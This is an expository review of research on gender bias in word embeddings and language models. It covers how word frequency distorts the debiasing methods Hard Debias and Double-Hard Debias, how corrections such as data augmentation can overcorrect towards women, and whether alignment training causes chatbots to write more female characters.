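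This design comes closest to controlling for word frequency. Every word appears in both rounds, so a word that is difficult because it is rare should be difficult in both, and the statistical model also gives each word its own baseline. The design doesn't test whether switching the genders causes more mistakes for rare words than for common ones, and it could hardly have done so with so few mistakes in total.

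Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026) do include word frequency in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, where they used 25 language models to predict how quickly some 800,000 people had responded in the human version of the test. Because people recognize common and short words faster, they first accounted for each word's frequency and length, then checked whether distances between word vectors improved the prediction. This removes the effect of frequency on people's reading speed, but not its effect on the vectors.

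The distances often helped predict how quickly people responded, but not always in the expected direction. People were slower when two words were further apart in most of the older models, but faster when the words were further apart in the large language models and GloVe. Training to reduce bias can't be the main reason, since GloVe has had none. The large models also separate names from ordinary words much more sharply than older models do, and people respond to names faster, so some of the large models' success may have little to do with gender. By one measure of fit, a word2vec model trained on 200 million words of television subtitles did slightly better than the best large model. In a follow-up with 4.7 million individual responses, *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026) found that older models such as word2vec generally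 predicted people's responses better.

The prompt tests therefore show that stereotyped associations persisted after the change from static embeddings to chatbots, at least in several models from 2024 and 2025, but they don't show whether word frequency plays a role. A direct test would give a chatbot pairs of words with similar meanings but very different frequencies, such as *doctor* and *physician*, and record which word in each pair it assigns to men more often. Matching the meanings matters because lists of common and rare words usually differ in subject as well.

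## How does word frequency interfere with removing gender from embeddings?

The best-studied methods for removing gender associations edit word vectors directly. They find the direction along which the vectors of feminine and masculine words differ, then remove that direction from every other word's vector. Word frequency interferes because it also affects the vectors. In Wikipedia, *he* is more than three times as common as *she*, so the difference between their vectors can reflect frequency as well as gender.

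### Hard Debias

The best-known method is Hard Debias, which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, each scaled to length 1.

The method starts from ten word pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. Subtracting the masculine vector from the feminine one in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These point in only roughly the same direction, partly because words have other uses (*man* can be a verb). Principal component analysis finds the line that best fits all ten. The gender direction, g, is a vector of length 1 along this line, and here it points towards feminine.

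The program then neutralizes every word w that is not gendered by definition, by subtracting the part of its vector that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

It rescales the result to length 1. Finally, it equalizes pairs such as *she* and *he*. It averages the two vectors, removes the gender component of the average to get ν, and places the two words at equal distances on either side:

new vectors = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

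The table shows an invented example in two dimensions, with g = (1, 0).

| Stage | *nurse* | *she* | *he* | Similarity of *nurse* to *she* | Similarity of *nurse* to *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Neutralized | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Equalized | (0, 1) | (0.63, 0.78) | (−0.63, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

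Neutralizing *nurse* subtracts its gender component, 0.6, and leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. But *nurse* is now closer to *he* than to *she*, so neutralizing alone has overcorrected. This happens because *she* and *he* also differ in their second number, which could reflect how common the words are. Equalizing fixes this, but only for the pairs on the list. A debiased word can therefore be exactly neutral between *she* and *he* and still be closer to one gender's words when a test uses other reference words.

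In the original study, crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 strongest *she*–*he* analogies to be stereotypes before debiasing and 6% afterward. The answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

Subtraction also has mathematical support. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for skip-gram and GloVe, it can have the same effect as training on text in which no word favors either member of the chosen pairs. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's statistics perfectly, that they have not been rescaled, and that all the difference vectors are removed, not only their main direction. Hard Debias as published does not meet either of the last two conditions. Even when all three hold, a word could be neutral between *man* and *woman* but not between *policeman* and *policewoman*,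 because the proof covers only the chosen pairs.

### Words that stay clustered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that a word's original gender association is easy to recover after Hard Debias. They took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using any information about gender. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words correctly labeled 88.9% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

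The clusters survive because subtraction barely changes how similar most words are to each other. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*. For two vectors of length 1, the gender direction contributes this much to their similarity:

contribution = (w · g) × (v · g)

Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average absolute gender component of 0.08 for 327 occupations. For two occupations with that component, gender contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity. It can contribute much more for strongly gendered words. By a related measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*.

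The remaining associations can affect applications. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, used sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", in which a program must work out whom *they* refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program's accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher when the answer fitted a gender stereotype. Hard Debias reduced the gap only to 14.3 points. It removed the adjectives' association with words like *she* but left about three quarters of their association with stereotypically feminine occupations.

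Some of the clustering may reflect frequency. Gonen and Goldberg labeled words by their position between *he* and *she* in the original vectors. If frequent words lean masculine regardless of their meaning, the masculine group will contain too many frequent words, and a program could partly separate the groups by frequency. But frequency can't explain all of the clustering, because the most extreme words, such as *petite* and *burly*, are plainly gendered.

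### How frequency tilts the gender direction

Frequency can also distort the gender direction. Suppose the first number in a vector measures gender, with positive values being feminine, and the second measures how common the word is. *She* minus *he* might be (1, −0.5), because *she* is more feminine and less common. Scaling this to length 1 gives g = (0.894, −0.447). The table shows the result of removing this tilted direction from three invented words.

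| Word | Original vector | Score along g | Vector after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, neutral | (0, 1) | −0.447 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Rare, neutral | (0, −1) | +0.447 | (−0.4, −0.8) |
| Average frequency, feminine | (0.5, 0) | +0.447 | (0.1, 0.2) |

The common word has no gender association, but its score along g is masculine, so removing that score makes the word feminine. For the same reason, the rare word becomes masculine, while the feminine word keeps a fifth of its association. The method thus overcorrects two words and undercorrects the third. Checking the result with the same g would not reveal these errors, because all three words would score exactly zero.

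Using ten word pairs helps reduce the effect of frequency if the masculine word is more common in some pairs and less common in others. In Wikipedia, *he*, *his*, *man* and *son* are more common than their feminine counterparts, but *male* and *boy* are less common. So some of the frequency effect may cancel out, but probably not all of it.

In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether word frequency affects these difference vectors. They trained GloVe on a billion words of English, then retrained it after duplicating the sentences that contained *boy*. The length of the *boy*–*girl* vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for the *man*–*woman* vector. The angles between the *boy*–*girl* vector and the other difference vectors also changed more than the angles among those other vectors. Changing the frequency of *daughter* had a similar effect.

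This is fairly weak evidence that word frequency interferes with debiasing. A vector's length can change without its direction changing, and Wang and colleagues do not report how far the combined direction from all ten pairs moved. The 1.8% change for *man* and *woman* may be ordinary variation between training runs, so some of the 5.8% change could be as well.

The experiment in which Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted sentences containing *he* gives stronger support, although they studied how to measure bias, not how to remove it. In GloVe, frequent and rare words shifted in opposite directions, as we would expect if the line between *he* and *she* had tilted. Rare reference words can also cause trouble. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues got better results after dropping *guy* and *gal* from their word pairs, and they suspect that the two words' low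 frequency was the problem.

### Double-Hard Debias

Wang and colleagues propose removing frequency before looking for gender. They build on Mu and Viswanath (2017), who found in *All-but-the-Top* that the word vectors in a set share a large common part, and that the main directions in which they otherwise vary largely follow word frequency. Removing the common part and the top two or three directions usually made the vectors agree better with human judgments of similarity. GloVe improved most on a test of rare words, where its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

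Double-Hard Debias works as follows:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the vectors vary.
3. Take the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words. For each direction in turn, remove it from these words, apply Hard Debias and sort the words into two clusters.
4. Choose the direction, u, whose removal makes the clusters match gender least.
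5. Remove u from all the words, calculate the gender direction again and apply Hard Debias.

In the invented example above, u would be the second number. Removing it changes the difference between *she* and *he* from (1, −0.5) to (1, 0). Hard Debias would then leave the two neutral words without a gender component and remove the feminine word's association completely.

These steps don't check whether u represents frequency. The procedure chose the second direction for GloVe, which probably does follow frequency, since the top two directions did in Mu and Viswanath's analysis. But for word2vec it chose the eighth, which might instead contain some of the gender information that Hard Debias misses.

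The table compares the results for GloVe vectors from Wikipedia. The pronoun tests measure how much better a program does when a pronoun fits an occupational stereotype, such as *he* for a physician. The harder sentences require general knowledge to resolve the pronoun, while the easier ones require only grammar. The last three rows give WEAT effect sizes for associations with women's and men's names.

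| Test | Original | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender (500 words each) | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Pronoun gap, harder sentences | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Pronoun gap, easier sentences | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Math and arts | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The extra step hardly affects the WEAT results, and the association between careers and men's names remains very strong. The clustering result looks better than it should, because Wang and colleagues chose u with the same test. The smaller pronoun gap is the most convincing evidence, because they didn't use that test to choose u.

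Even there, removing frequency may not explain most of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues applied plain Hard Debias to every word, including gendered ones, the gap for harder sentences fell to 10.4. Double-Hard Debias may also remove gender from the pronouns. In *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021), a model that used the published Double-Hard Debias vectors treated *he* and *she* almost identically. If so, 10.4 is the fairer comparison, and removing u explains only 2.7 points of the 12-point improvement over Hard Debias.

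These tests also focus on names, occupations and strongly gendered words. They don't show whether the method removes the slight masculine lean of very common words such as *of*, or whether it works equally well on common and rare words.

### Does it answer the clustering objection?

Double-Hard Debias does well on the clustering test. For word2vec, the clusters' match with gender falls from 74.3% with Hard Debias to 52.3% with Double-Hard Debias, about what chance would produce with 1,000 words. However, the match is still 71.0% when the test uses only the 100 most gendered words on each side. The 74.3% is also much lower than the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg found for Hard Debias on word2vec with 500 words from each side. This difference may come from details such as whether the vectors have length 1, and it makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

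An outside test was less favorable. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) trained word2vec on a small corpus and clustered 91 stereotyped occupations. The clusters matched the stereotypes 58.0% of the time in the original vectors, 58.3% after Hard Debias and 57.1% after Double-Hard Debias. These differences are well within the variation between runs. But the test left little room for improvement, because the original match was already low and chance alone would give about 54% with so few words.

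Poor clustering also doesn't prove that gender is gone. The iterative method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to separate feminine, masculine and neutral words, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats with a new classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares this method with a simpler one that removes a single direction, the difference between the average feminine and average masculine vectors.

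After that single removal, a linear classifier was right only 34% of the time, about what guessing among three groups would give. The clusters were also almost unrelated to gender, with an agreement of 0.53% on a scale from 0% to 100%. But a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries between groups, still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy. After 35 rounds of the iterative method, its accuracy was 85.0%. Wang and colleagues did not report a classifier test of this kind, so their results answer the objection about clusters but not the broader objection that gender remains recoverable.

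### What removing directions costs

If gender information remains, an obvious response is to remove more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi tested this with GloVe, word2vec and fastText in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026). They applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words, then removed progressively more of the components. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation between the pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

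When Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, the average score along the gender direction fell close to zero in all three sets of vectors. This is almost true by definition, because the first component is the usual gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components. No single component seemed to contain the stereotypes that WEAT measures.

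Meanwhile, the vectors moved further from their original positions, and words kept fewer of their original nearest neighbors. The first of these results is inevitable. After removing k components, the distance that a vector v has moved is

distance = √((v · u₁)² + (v · u₂)² + … + (v · uₖ)²)

This sum can't shrink as k grows, so the distance is weak evidence of lost meaning. The change in neighbors is better evidence of damage, but some of that change may be desirable. For example, *nurse* should arguably lose *receptionist* as a close neighbor if gender was the main thing the two words had in common.

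Mu and Viswanath's results show that removing a direction doesn't always harm the vectors. Double-Hard Debias also kept GloVe's overall score on analogies almost unchanged (70.4% compared with 70.8%). However, it scored 2.7 to 6.8 points lower than Hard Debias on all four tests of sorting words into categories, such as animals and foods. On three of the four, it also did no better than the original vectors.

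Debiasing can also remove legitimate gender information. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that subtraction can weaken the link between *pregnant* and *mother*, which a program may need to work out whom a sentence is about. In the small-corpus test by Yarrabelly and colleagues, Double-Hard Debias reduced correct answers to analogies between words gendered by definition from 72% to 32%. It also raised stereotyped answers from 17.5% to 25%, whereas Hard Debias cut them to 8% and left the correct ones intact.

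*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* shows that removing gender from embeddings can make a model treat *he* and *she* equally without making it accurate. The model had to decide whether sentences such as "A person prepared a meal" imply that he, or she, prepared a meal. Neither inference is valid. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the model gave an average probability of 88% to the *he* inference and 31% to the *she* inference. With Double-Hard Debias, both probabilities were about 82%.

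For nouns such as *man* and *woman*, the difference between genders grew. The probability that *person* implied the masculine noun rose from 20% to 27%, while for feminine nouns it rose only from 4% to 5%. Hard Debias lowered the masculine probability to 13%. So the extra step didn't remove the masculine default for these nouns, and may have strengthened it.

### Why a symmetric method can have asymmetric results

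Subtraction applies the same formula to every word, but feminine and masculine associations need not have the same structure. Van der Wal and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in a small language model they trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. A single number in each word's vector, which they call the gender unit, separated feminine from masculine words with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole vector.

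The gender unit mainly distinguished feminine words from all others. The information that distinguished masculine words was spread over the rest of the vector. This fits the idea that masculine is the default and feminine is the marked exception.

They then applied the iterative method from *Null It Out* to the model's word vectors and tracked eight occupations with strong gender associations. One round greatly reduced the feminine associations of *receptionist*, *nurse*, *librarian* and *therapist*, but increased the average masculine association of *mechanic*, *engineer*, *scientist* and *architect*. Both kinds of association fell clearly only after a few more rounds.

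The invented scores below show how this can happen. Each word's score combines a part in the gender unit with a part spread over the other numbers. One round of debiasing removes only the gender unit.

| Word | Part in the gender unit | Part spread over the rest | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| *librarian* | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
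| *engineer* | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| *mechanic* | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The average for the two feminine words falls from +0.45 to 0, while the average for the two masculine words moves from −0.30 to −0.35. *Nurse* ends up slightly masculine. *Engineer* becomes more masculine because it loses a small feminine part that had partly offset its masculine association. The average over all four words changes from +0.075 to −0.175, so the vocabulary as a whole now leans masculine.

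Overcorrection can therefore create a masculine lean as well as a feminine one. The outcome depends on where the model stores each association and how much of it the method removes. Three rounds gave the best compromise in this model, and further rounds made it noticeably worse at predicting text.

The evidence for this asymmetry comes from eight occupations in one small model, and the asymmetry did not carry over to the model's later processing. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with versions about a man and a woman. On this test, the first round mainly reduced *masculine* associations, the opposite of what happened in the word vectors, and they could not explain why. A change in word vectors therefore does not reliably predict which gender will benefit in an application.

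Frequency also affected when the associations formed. Early in training, an occupation's frequency was a better predictor of its gender score than the gendered words around it or the share of women in the job. *Nurse* (783 occurrences in the training text) became feminine sooner than *receptionist* (66). Later, frequency mattered less, and the correlation between gender scores and employment figures rose to about 0.4.

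Debiasing worked much better after 40 passes through the text than after one, because by then the model had concentrated more of its gender information in one place. If rare words go through the same process more slowly, a fixed number of rounds could remove the association from *nurse* but leave much of it in *receptionist*. Van der Wal and colleagues did not test this, but they could by comparing common and rare occupations after each round.

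## Can adding feminine associations to masculine words create a feminine bias?

Adding feminine associations to masculine words can create a feminine bias. The same amount of feminine text can make a rare word feminine while barely affecting a common one, and a correction that suits frequent words can make neutral words feminine. Many recent chatbots also write about more women than men, but it is less clear whether attempts to reduce bias caused this.

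### Ways to add associations

The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps the gendered words in a training text and adds the altered copy to the original. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) makes the swaps with a two-way dictionary of pairs such as *he* and *she* or *king* and *queen*. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" is paired with a second sentence about a man, and the model trains on both.

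This method is symmetric, because every masculine context produces a feminine one and the reverse. It also removes much of the frequency imbalance between gendered words. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, *he* and *she* would each occur about 15.3 million times after swapping. (*Her* would be more common than *him* or *his*, because it corresponds to both.)

Swapping every gendered word can produce nonsense, such as a passage in which Elizabeth is a king. A refined version leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to a named person, but this also leaves the imbalance in those sentences. *It's All in the Name* proposes swapping names as well. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, add that dictionary swaps can produce ungrammatical text and don't reduce bias in words outside the dictionary.

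Another option is to swap gendered words only in sentences that fit a stereotype. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) does this to make a deliberately anti-stereotypical text from Wikipedia sentences. This method treats both genders alike, but it reverses associations instead of neutralizing them. A masculine word with 90 masculine and 30 feminine contexts would end up with 120 feminine contexts and no masculine ones.

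Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 750 examples, 50 for each of 15 occupations. Each example contains both an "agentic" word, for qualities such as competence, and a "communal" word, for qualities such as kindness, so the set is balanced. A set that contained only female engineers would be unbalanced unless it also included examples such as male nurses.

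Preference training gives a model pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) uses it to favor unbiased answers over biased ones. The choice of which answers count as better determines whether the result is symmetric. *BiasFreeBench* also includes a method that trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then changes the original by the same amount in the opposite direction, but the formula doesn't ensure that the change stops at neutral.

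The simplest method is to ask for equal representation in the prompt. Unlike an instruction not to default to men, this request is symmetric between genders, at least in its wording.

### The same number of examples for every word

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two words each occur three times as often near masculine words as near feminine ones, and a developer adds 800 feminine contexts to each.

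| Word | Masculine contexts | Feminine contexts | Feminine share before | Feminine share after adding 800 | Additions needed for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90,000 | 30,000 | 25% | 25.5% | 60,000 |
| Rare | 90 | 30 | 25% | 90.2% | 60 |

The common word's association barely changes, while the rare word becomes strongly feminine. Both words started with the same association, so the difference comes entirely from their frequency. Swapping avoids this problem because the number of added contexts grows with the number of existing ones. The common word would end up with 120,000 contexts of each gender, and the rare word with 120 of each.

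The right number of additions also depends on what counts as neutral. In the Wikipedia corpus, the eight masculine reference words together occur about three times as often as the feminine ones. Both words in the table are already close to neutral by PMI, which adjusts for this difference. If the developer added 60,000 feminine contexts to the common word, its PMI-based score would rise to about log(24.8 / 8.4) ≈ 1.1, not far below the 1.32 of *nurse*. A word can therefore be split evenly between masculine and feminine contexts and still be clearly feminine compared with the rest of the vocabulary. Swapping the whole text avoids this conflict too, since it makes masculine and feminine words about equally common.

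This arithmetic applies best to a model that learns from all the text at once. Fine-tuning comes last and can have a disproportionate effect, so 800 examples might well change the gender association of even the common word.

### A shift of the same size for every word

A correction can also go wrong if it ignores differences between words. Suppose frequent words have an average association score of −0.04, and a developer adds 0.04 to every word's score to compensate. The scores below are also invented.

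| Word | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *of* | −0.04 | 0 | neutral |
| *captain* | −0.12 | −0.08 | still masculine |
| *gasket* | −0.02 | +0.02 | masculine to feminine |
| *lantern* | 0 | +0.04 | neutral to feminine |
| *necklace* | +0.14 | +0.18 | more feminine |

The shift changes the average gender lean over all words but not their ranking from most masculine to most feminine. OpenAI's embedding model likewise leans feminine overall and keeps many stereotypes, though nobody has shown that a correction caused its lean.

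In a larger vocabulary, the effect could be hard to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 frequent words with an average score of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and 9,000 rarer words with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the shift has this effect:

| Words | Share leaning feminine before | Share leaning feminine after |
|---|---|---|
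| 1,000 frequent words | 16% | 50% |
| 9,000 rarer words | 50% | 69% |
| All 10,000 words, each counted once | 47% | 67% |
| All words, weighted by use | 24% | 54% |

The last row uses Zipf's law, under which the 1,000 frequent words account for about 76% of all occurrences. A developer who checked ordinary pages of text would find a nearly even gender split, although two thirds of the words in the vocabulary now lean feminine. The opposite error is also possible. Removing a gender direction from a small model made some masculine occupations more masculine.

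### Neutral wording

Instead of adding feminine contexts, a developer can replace gendered words with neutral ones, such as *firefighter* for *fireman* and *they* for *he* or *she*. This shouldn't turn a masculine word feminine, because it removes both masculine and feminine contexts.

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) fine-tuned three models on about half a million words of such text. They then tested them on 262 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, with one sentence fitting a stereotype better. The score is how often a model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, so a neutral model should score 50%. After three passes through the text, the score of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, fell from 60.2% to 49.0%. The other two models' scores fell by 3 to 4 points and stayed above 50%.

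RoBERTa's final score is not evidence of overcorrection, because it is below 50% by fewer than three sentence pairs. The score also averages 55% for sentences that express a stereotype and 40% for sentences that contradict one, so two opposite imbalances partly cancel out. On a test built from Reddit comments, RoBERTa changed little, and another model, PHI-1.5, became more stereotyped.

In a companion study, *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy trained word2vec from scratch on 250 million words, once with the original text and once with neutral wording. The plain WEAT score for careers and family fell from 1.28 to 1.06, so much of the association remained. For science and the arts, the plain score hardly changed (0.20 to 0.19), while the effect size rose from 0.86 to 1.04. This approach leaves names in place, so a sentence about a firefighter called Zachary still links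 the job with a man. Neutral wording seems less likely to overcorrect than adding feminine contexts, but it also leaves more of the original bias.

### More women, in much the same order

The clearest evidence of a feminine lean in chatbots comes from the stories they write. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen and colleagues had each of ten models write 75 story openings about a person in each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name, and this inference was correct for almost 99% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand.

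Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. To measure the level, Chen and colleagues compared the models with the American workforce:

average deviation = average over occupations of (male share in the stories − male share in the workforce)

All ten models wrote about a smaller share of men than the workforce would suggest, with gaps ranging from 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B to 29 in Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. They also wrote about a larger share of women than people's estimates of who does each job would suggest.

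The ordering was much more conventional. Chen and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of occupations:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Gemini 2.0 Flash's ordering had a tau of 0.64 with people's estimates (about 82% of pairs in the same order) and 0.54 with the workforce (about 77%). All ten models' orderings were closer to people's estimates than to the workforce, although the gap was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54).

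Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. This may be partly an artefact, because the labor statistics sometimes give a single figure for several occupations, such as writers and authors, and the resulting ties make a high tau harder to reach. The estimates also date from 2003, so some stereotypes may have changed. Still, the ordering of occupations clearly persisted despite the change in level.

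*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) found a similar pattern in twelve models. The models wrote more female characters, often sided with women in descriptions of relationship conflicts, and slightly favored women in decisions such as hiring. Stereotypes were strong when the models invented a character for an occupation (0.57 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) and weaker when the prompt gave a character trait instead (0 to 0.32). Male characters appeared mostly in stereotypically male roles or with stereotypically male traits.

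A general shift towards women can also look like a reversed stereotype. *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) describes giving GPT models forty sentences supposedly written by schoolchildren, half with masculine stereotypes and half with feminine ones. The models attributed masculine sentences to girls more often than feminine sentences to boys. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo always chose a female writer for a misspelled sentence about playing football with a cousin called Michael. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that this reflects society, where efforts to bring women into masculine roles have gone further than efforts to bring men into feminine ones.

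A uniform shift toward choosing girls would alone produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model initially chooses a girl for 20% of masculine sentences and a boy for 20% of feminine ones. If the odds of choosing a girl quadruple for every sentence, the model will choose a girl for 50% of the masculine sentences but a boy for only 6% of the feminine ones. It will still associate football with boys more than it does dolls, although it will now often choose a girl for both.

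In rare cases, the association seems to reverse. Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, asked models to act as urban planners and choose between two facilities for a community that was 80% male or 80% female. One answer recommended a shopping mall for the male community because "men are more likely to engage in shopping activities compared to women". This swaps men and women in a stereotype, which goes further than a general lean towards women. But it is a single answer chosen as a case study, and Su and colleagues don't report how often such reversals happened. The usual problem was ordinary stereotyping, with GPT-4 using links between gender and places to justify its choice in 94.5% of answers.

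### What happens when users ask for balance

Chatbots don't lean feminine in every task. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models the same questions, and also had the models write scripts and other media about a person doing each job or household task.

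Across the five general-purpose models, direct answers implied that men do 44% of the tasks on average, while 66% of the characters in the media were men. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% in direct answers to 79% in the media. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Kazemi and colleagues think the difference comes from the nationalities, languages and roles in their prompts, and from how each study identified a character's gender. The shift toward men was much stronger in Hindi and Yoruba prompts than in English prompts about the same countries.

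They then added one of three instructions to the prompts:

| Instruction | Correlation between GPT-5.1 and local people's views | Effect on gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.45 | – |
| Include balanced representation across genders | −0.22 | overshoots towards women in seven of eight models |
| Don't default to a male protagonist | −0.09 | overshoots towards women in seven of eight models |
| Match the actual demographics of the country | no reliable gain | no overshoot |

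The symmetric instruction didn't produce a symmetric result. It changed GPT-5.1's correlation slightly more than the instruction that mentioned only men.

Adding the same amount to every role's score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the fall from +0.45 to −0.22 shows that the request for balance did more than add women equally across all roles. The stereotypes didn't necessarily reverse, though, because with only 22 roles, a correlation of −0.22 could easily come from scores unrelated to people's views.

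A model that followed the instruction perfectly would make half the characters in every role women, and its output would no longer track local views, so a low correlation isn't a failure in itself. The overshoot towards women is better evidence of overcorrection than the low correlation. Kazemi and colleagues didn't test an instruction unrelated to gender, so some of the change might come from adding any extra sentence to the prompt.

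### Did training cause the feminine lean?

Many researchers suspect that the preference for women comes from alignment training, the fine-tuning and preference training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful. Chen and colleagues support this by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019, before such training was common. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. But GPT-4o is also much larger and has newer training text, and GPT-2 XL was never trained to follow a request for a story, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Pikuliak writes that the stage at which the preference arises "remains unclear".

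A better test compares one model before and after the training, as Su and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether men or women were more likely to be in each of 62 places. The base model's results favored men for every place, while the tuned version's results favored women for some places and kept many of the usual stereotypes.

However, the question always named men first, and a base model may favor the first option. Even the tuned version was very sensitive to the order. When Su and colleagues named women first, its share of answers for men differed by an average of 55 percentage points from that with the other wordings. They also caution that their comparisons between stages show trends and don't establish causes.

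The most informative test is of OLMo 3 7B, a newer version of the open OLMo model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) generated 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations with the base model and with each of three later versions. The first later version was trained on example answers (SFT), the second also had preference training (DPO), and the third was trained on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR).

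The table shows the ratio of each version's odds of writing about a woman (the share of women divided by the share of men) to the base model's odds. The last column applies that ratio to an occupation that starts with 30% women.

| Version | Odds relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | 30% women would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 50% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 54% |
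| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 57% |

This is good evidence that tuned versions of the same model write about more women. Most of the change had already appeared in the SFT version, and the later increases are small enough to be due to chance.

But the model already leaned toward women before this training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the base model wrote about a higher share of women than there are in the American workforce. Thaler and colleagues found the reverse in the original OLMo, whose base model wrote about even fewer women than appeared in its training text. The two studies used different prompts and the models learned from different text, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

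Different prompts could also explain some of the largest shift, which occurred between the base model and the SFT version. The tuned versions received an instruction to write a story, while the base model received a description of the task and the first words of a story to continue. Both prompts mentioned gender and ethnicity as details to fill in, which may have encouraged diversity.

The fine-tuning examples don't explain the shift either. They contained only 7.7% more feminine words than masculine ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations were masculine. If the model had simply copied these associations, it should have written about more men.

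Gadhia and colleagues conclude that training raised the share of women but stereotypes persisted. Carpenters and mechanics were still by far the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Their statistical model assumes that each training stage multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every occupation, so the odds ratios can't show whether the order of occupations changed in smaller ways.

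Preference training could produce a lean that nobody asked for. Pikuliak points out that current methods judge answers to individual prompts, not the balance across many answers. A person who slightly prefers a story about a female surgeon isn't making an obviously biased choice, but the preference can add up. In the standard form of this training, the best possible result is

new odds of a woman = old odds × exp(d / β)

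Here d is how much higher the average reward is for stories about women, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behavior. If both are 0.1, the odds that a story is about a woman rise by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in every occupation. A small preference could therefore considerably raise the share of stories about women without changing how the occupations rank by that share.

No one seems to have shown that real reward models (the programs that score answers during training) have such a preference. Su and colleagues asked two of them whether men or women were more likely to be in each of 62 places, and each model chose men for 38. Both also chose women for kitchens and men for garages, so they would tend to reinforce stereotypes. But the test did not have them judge which of two stories was better.

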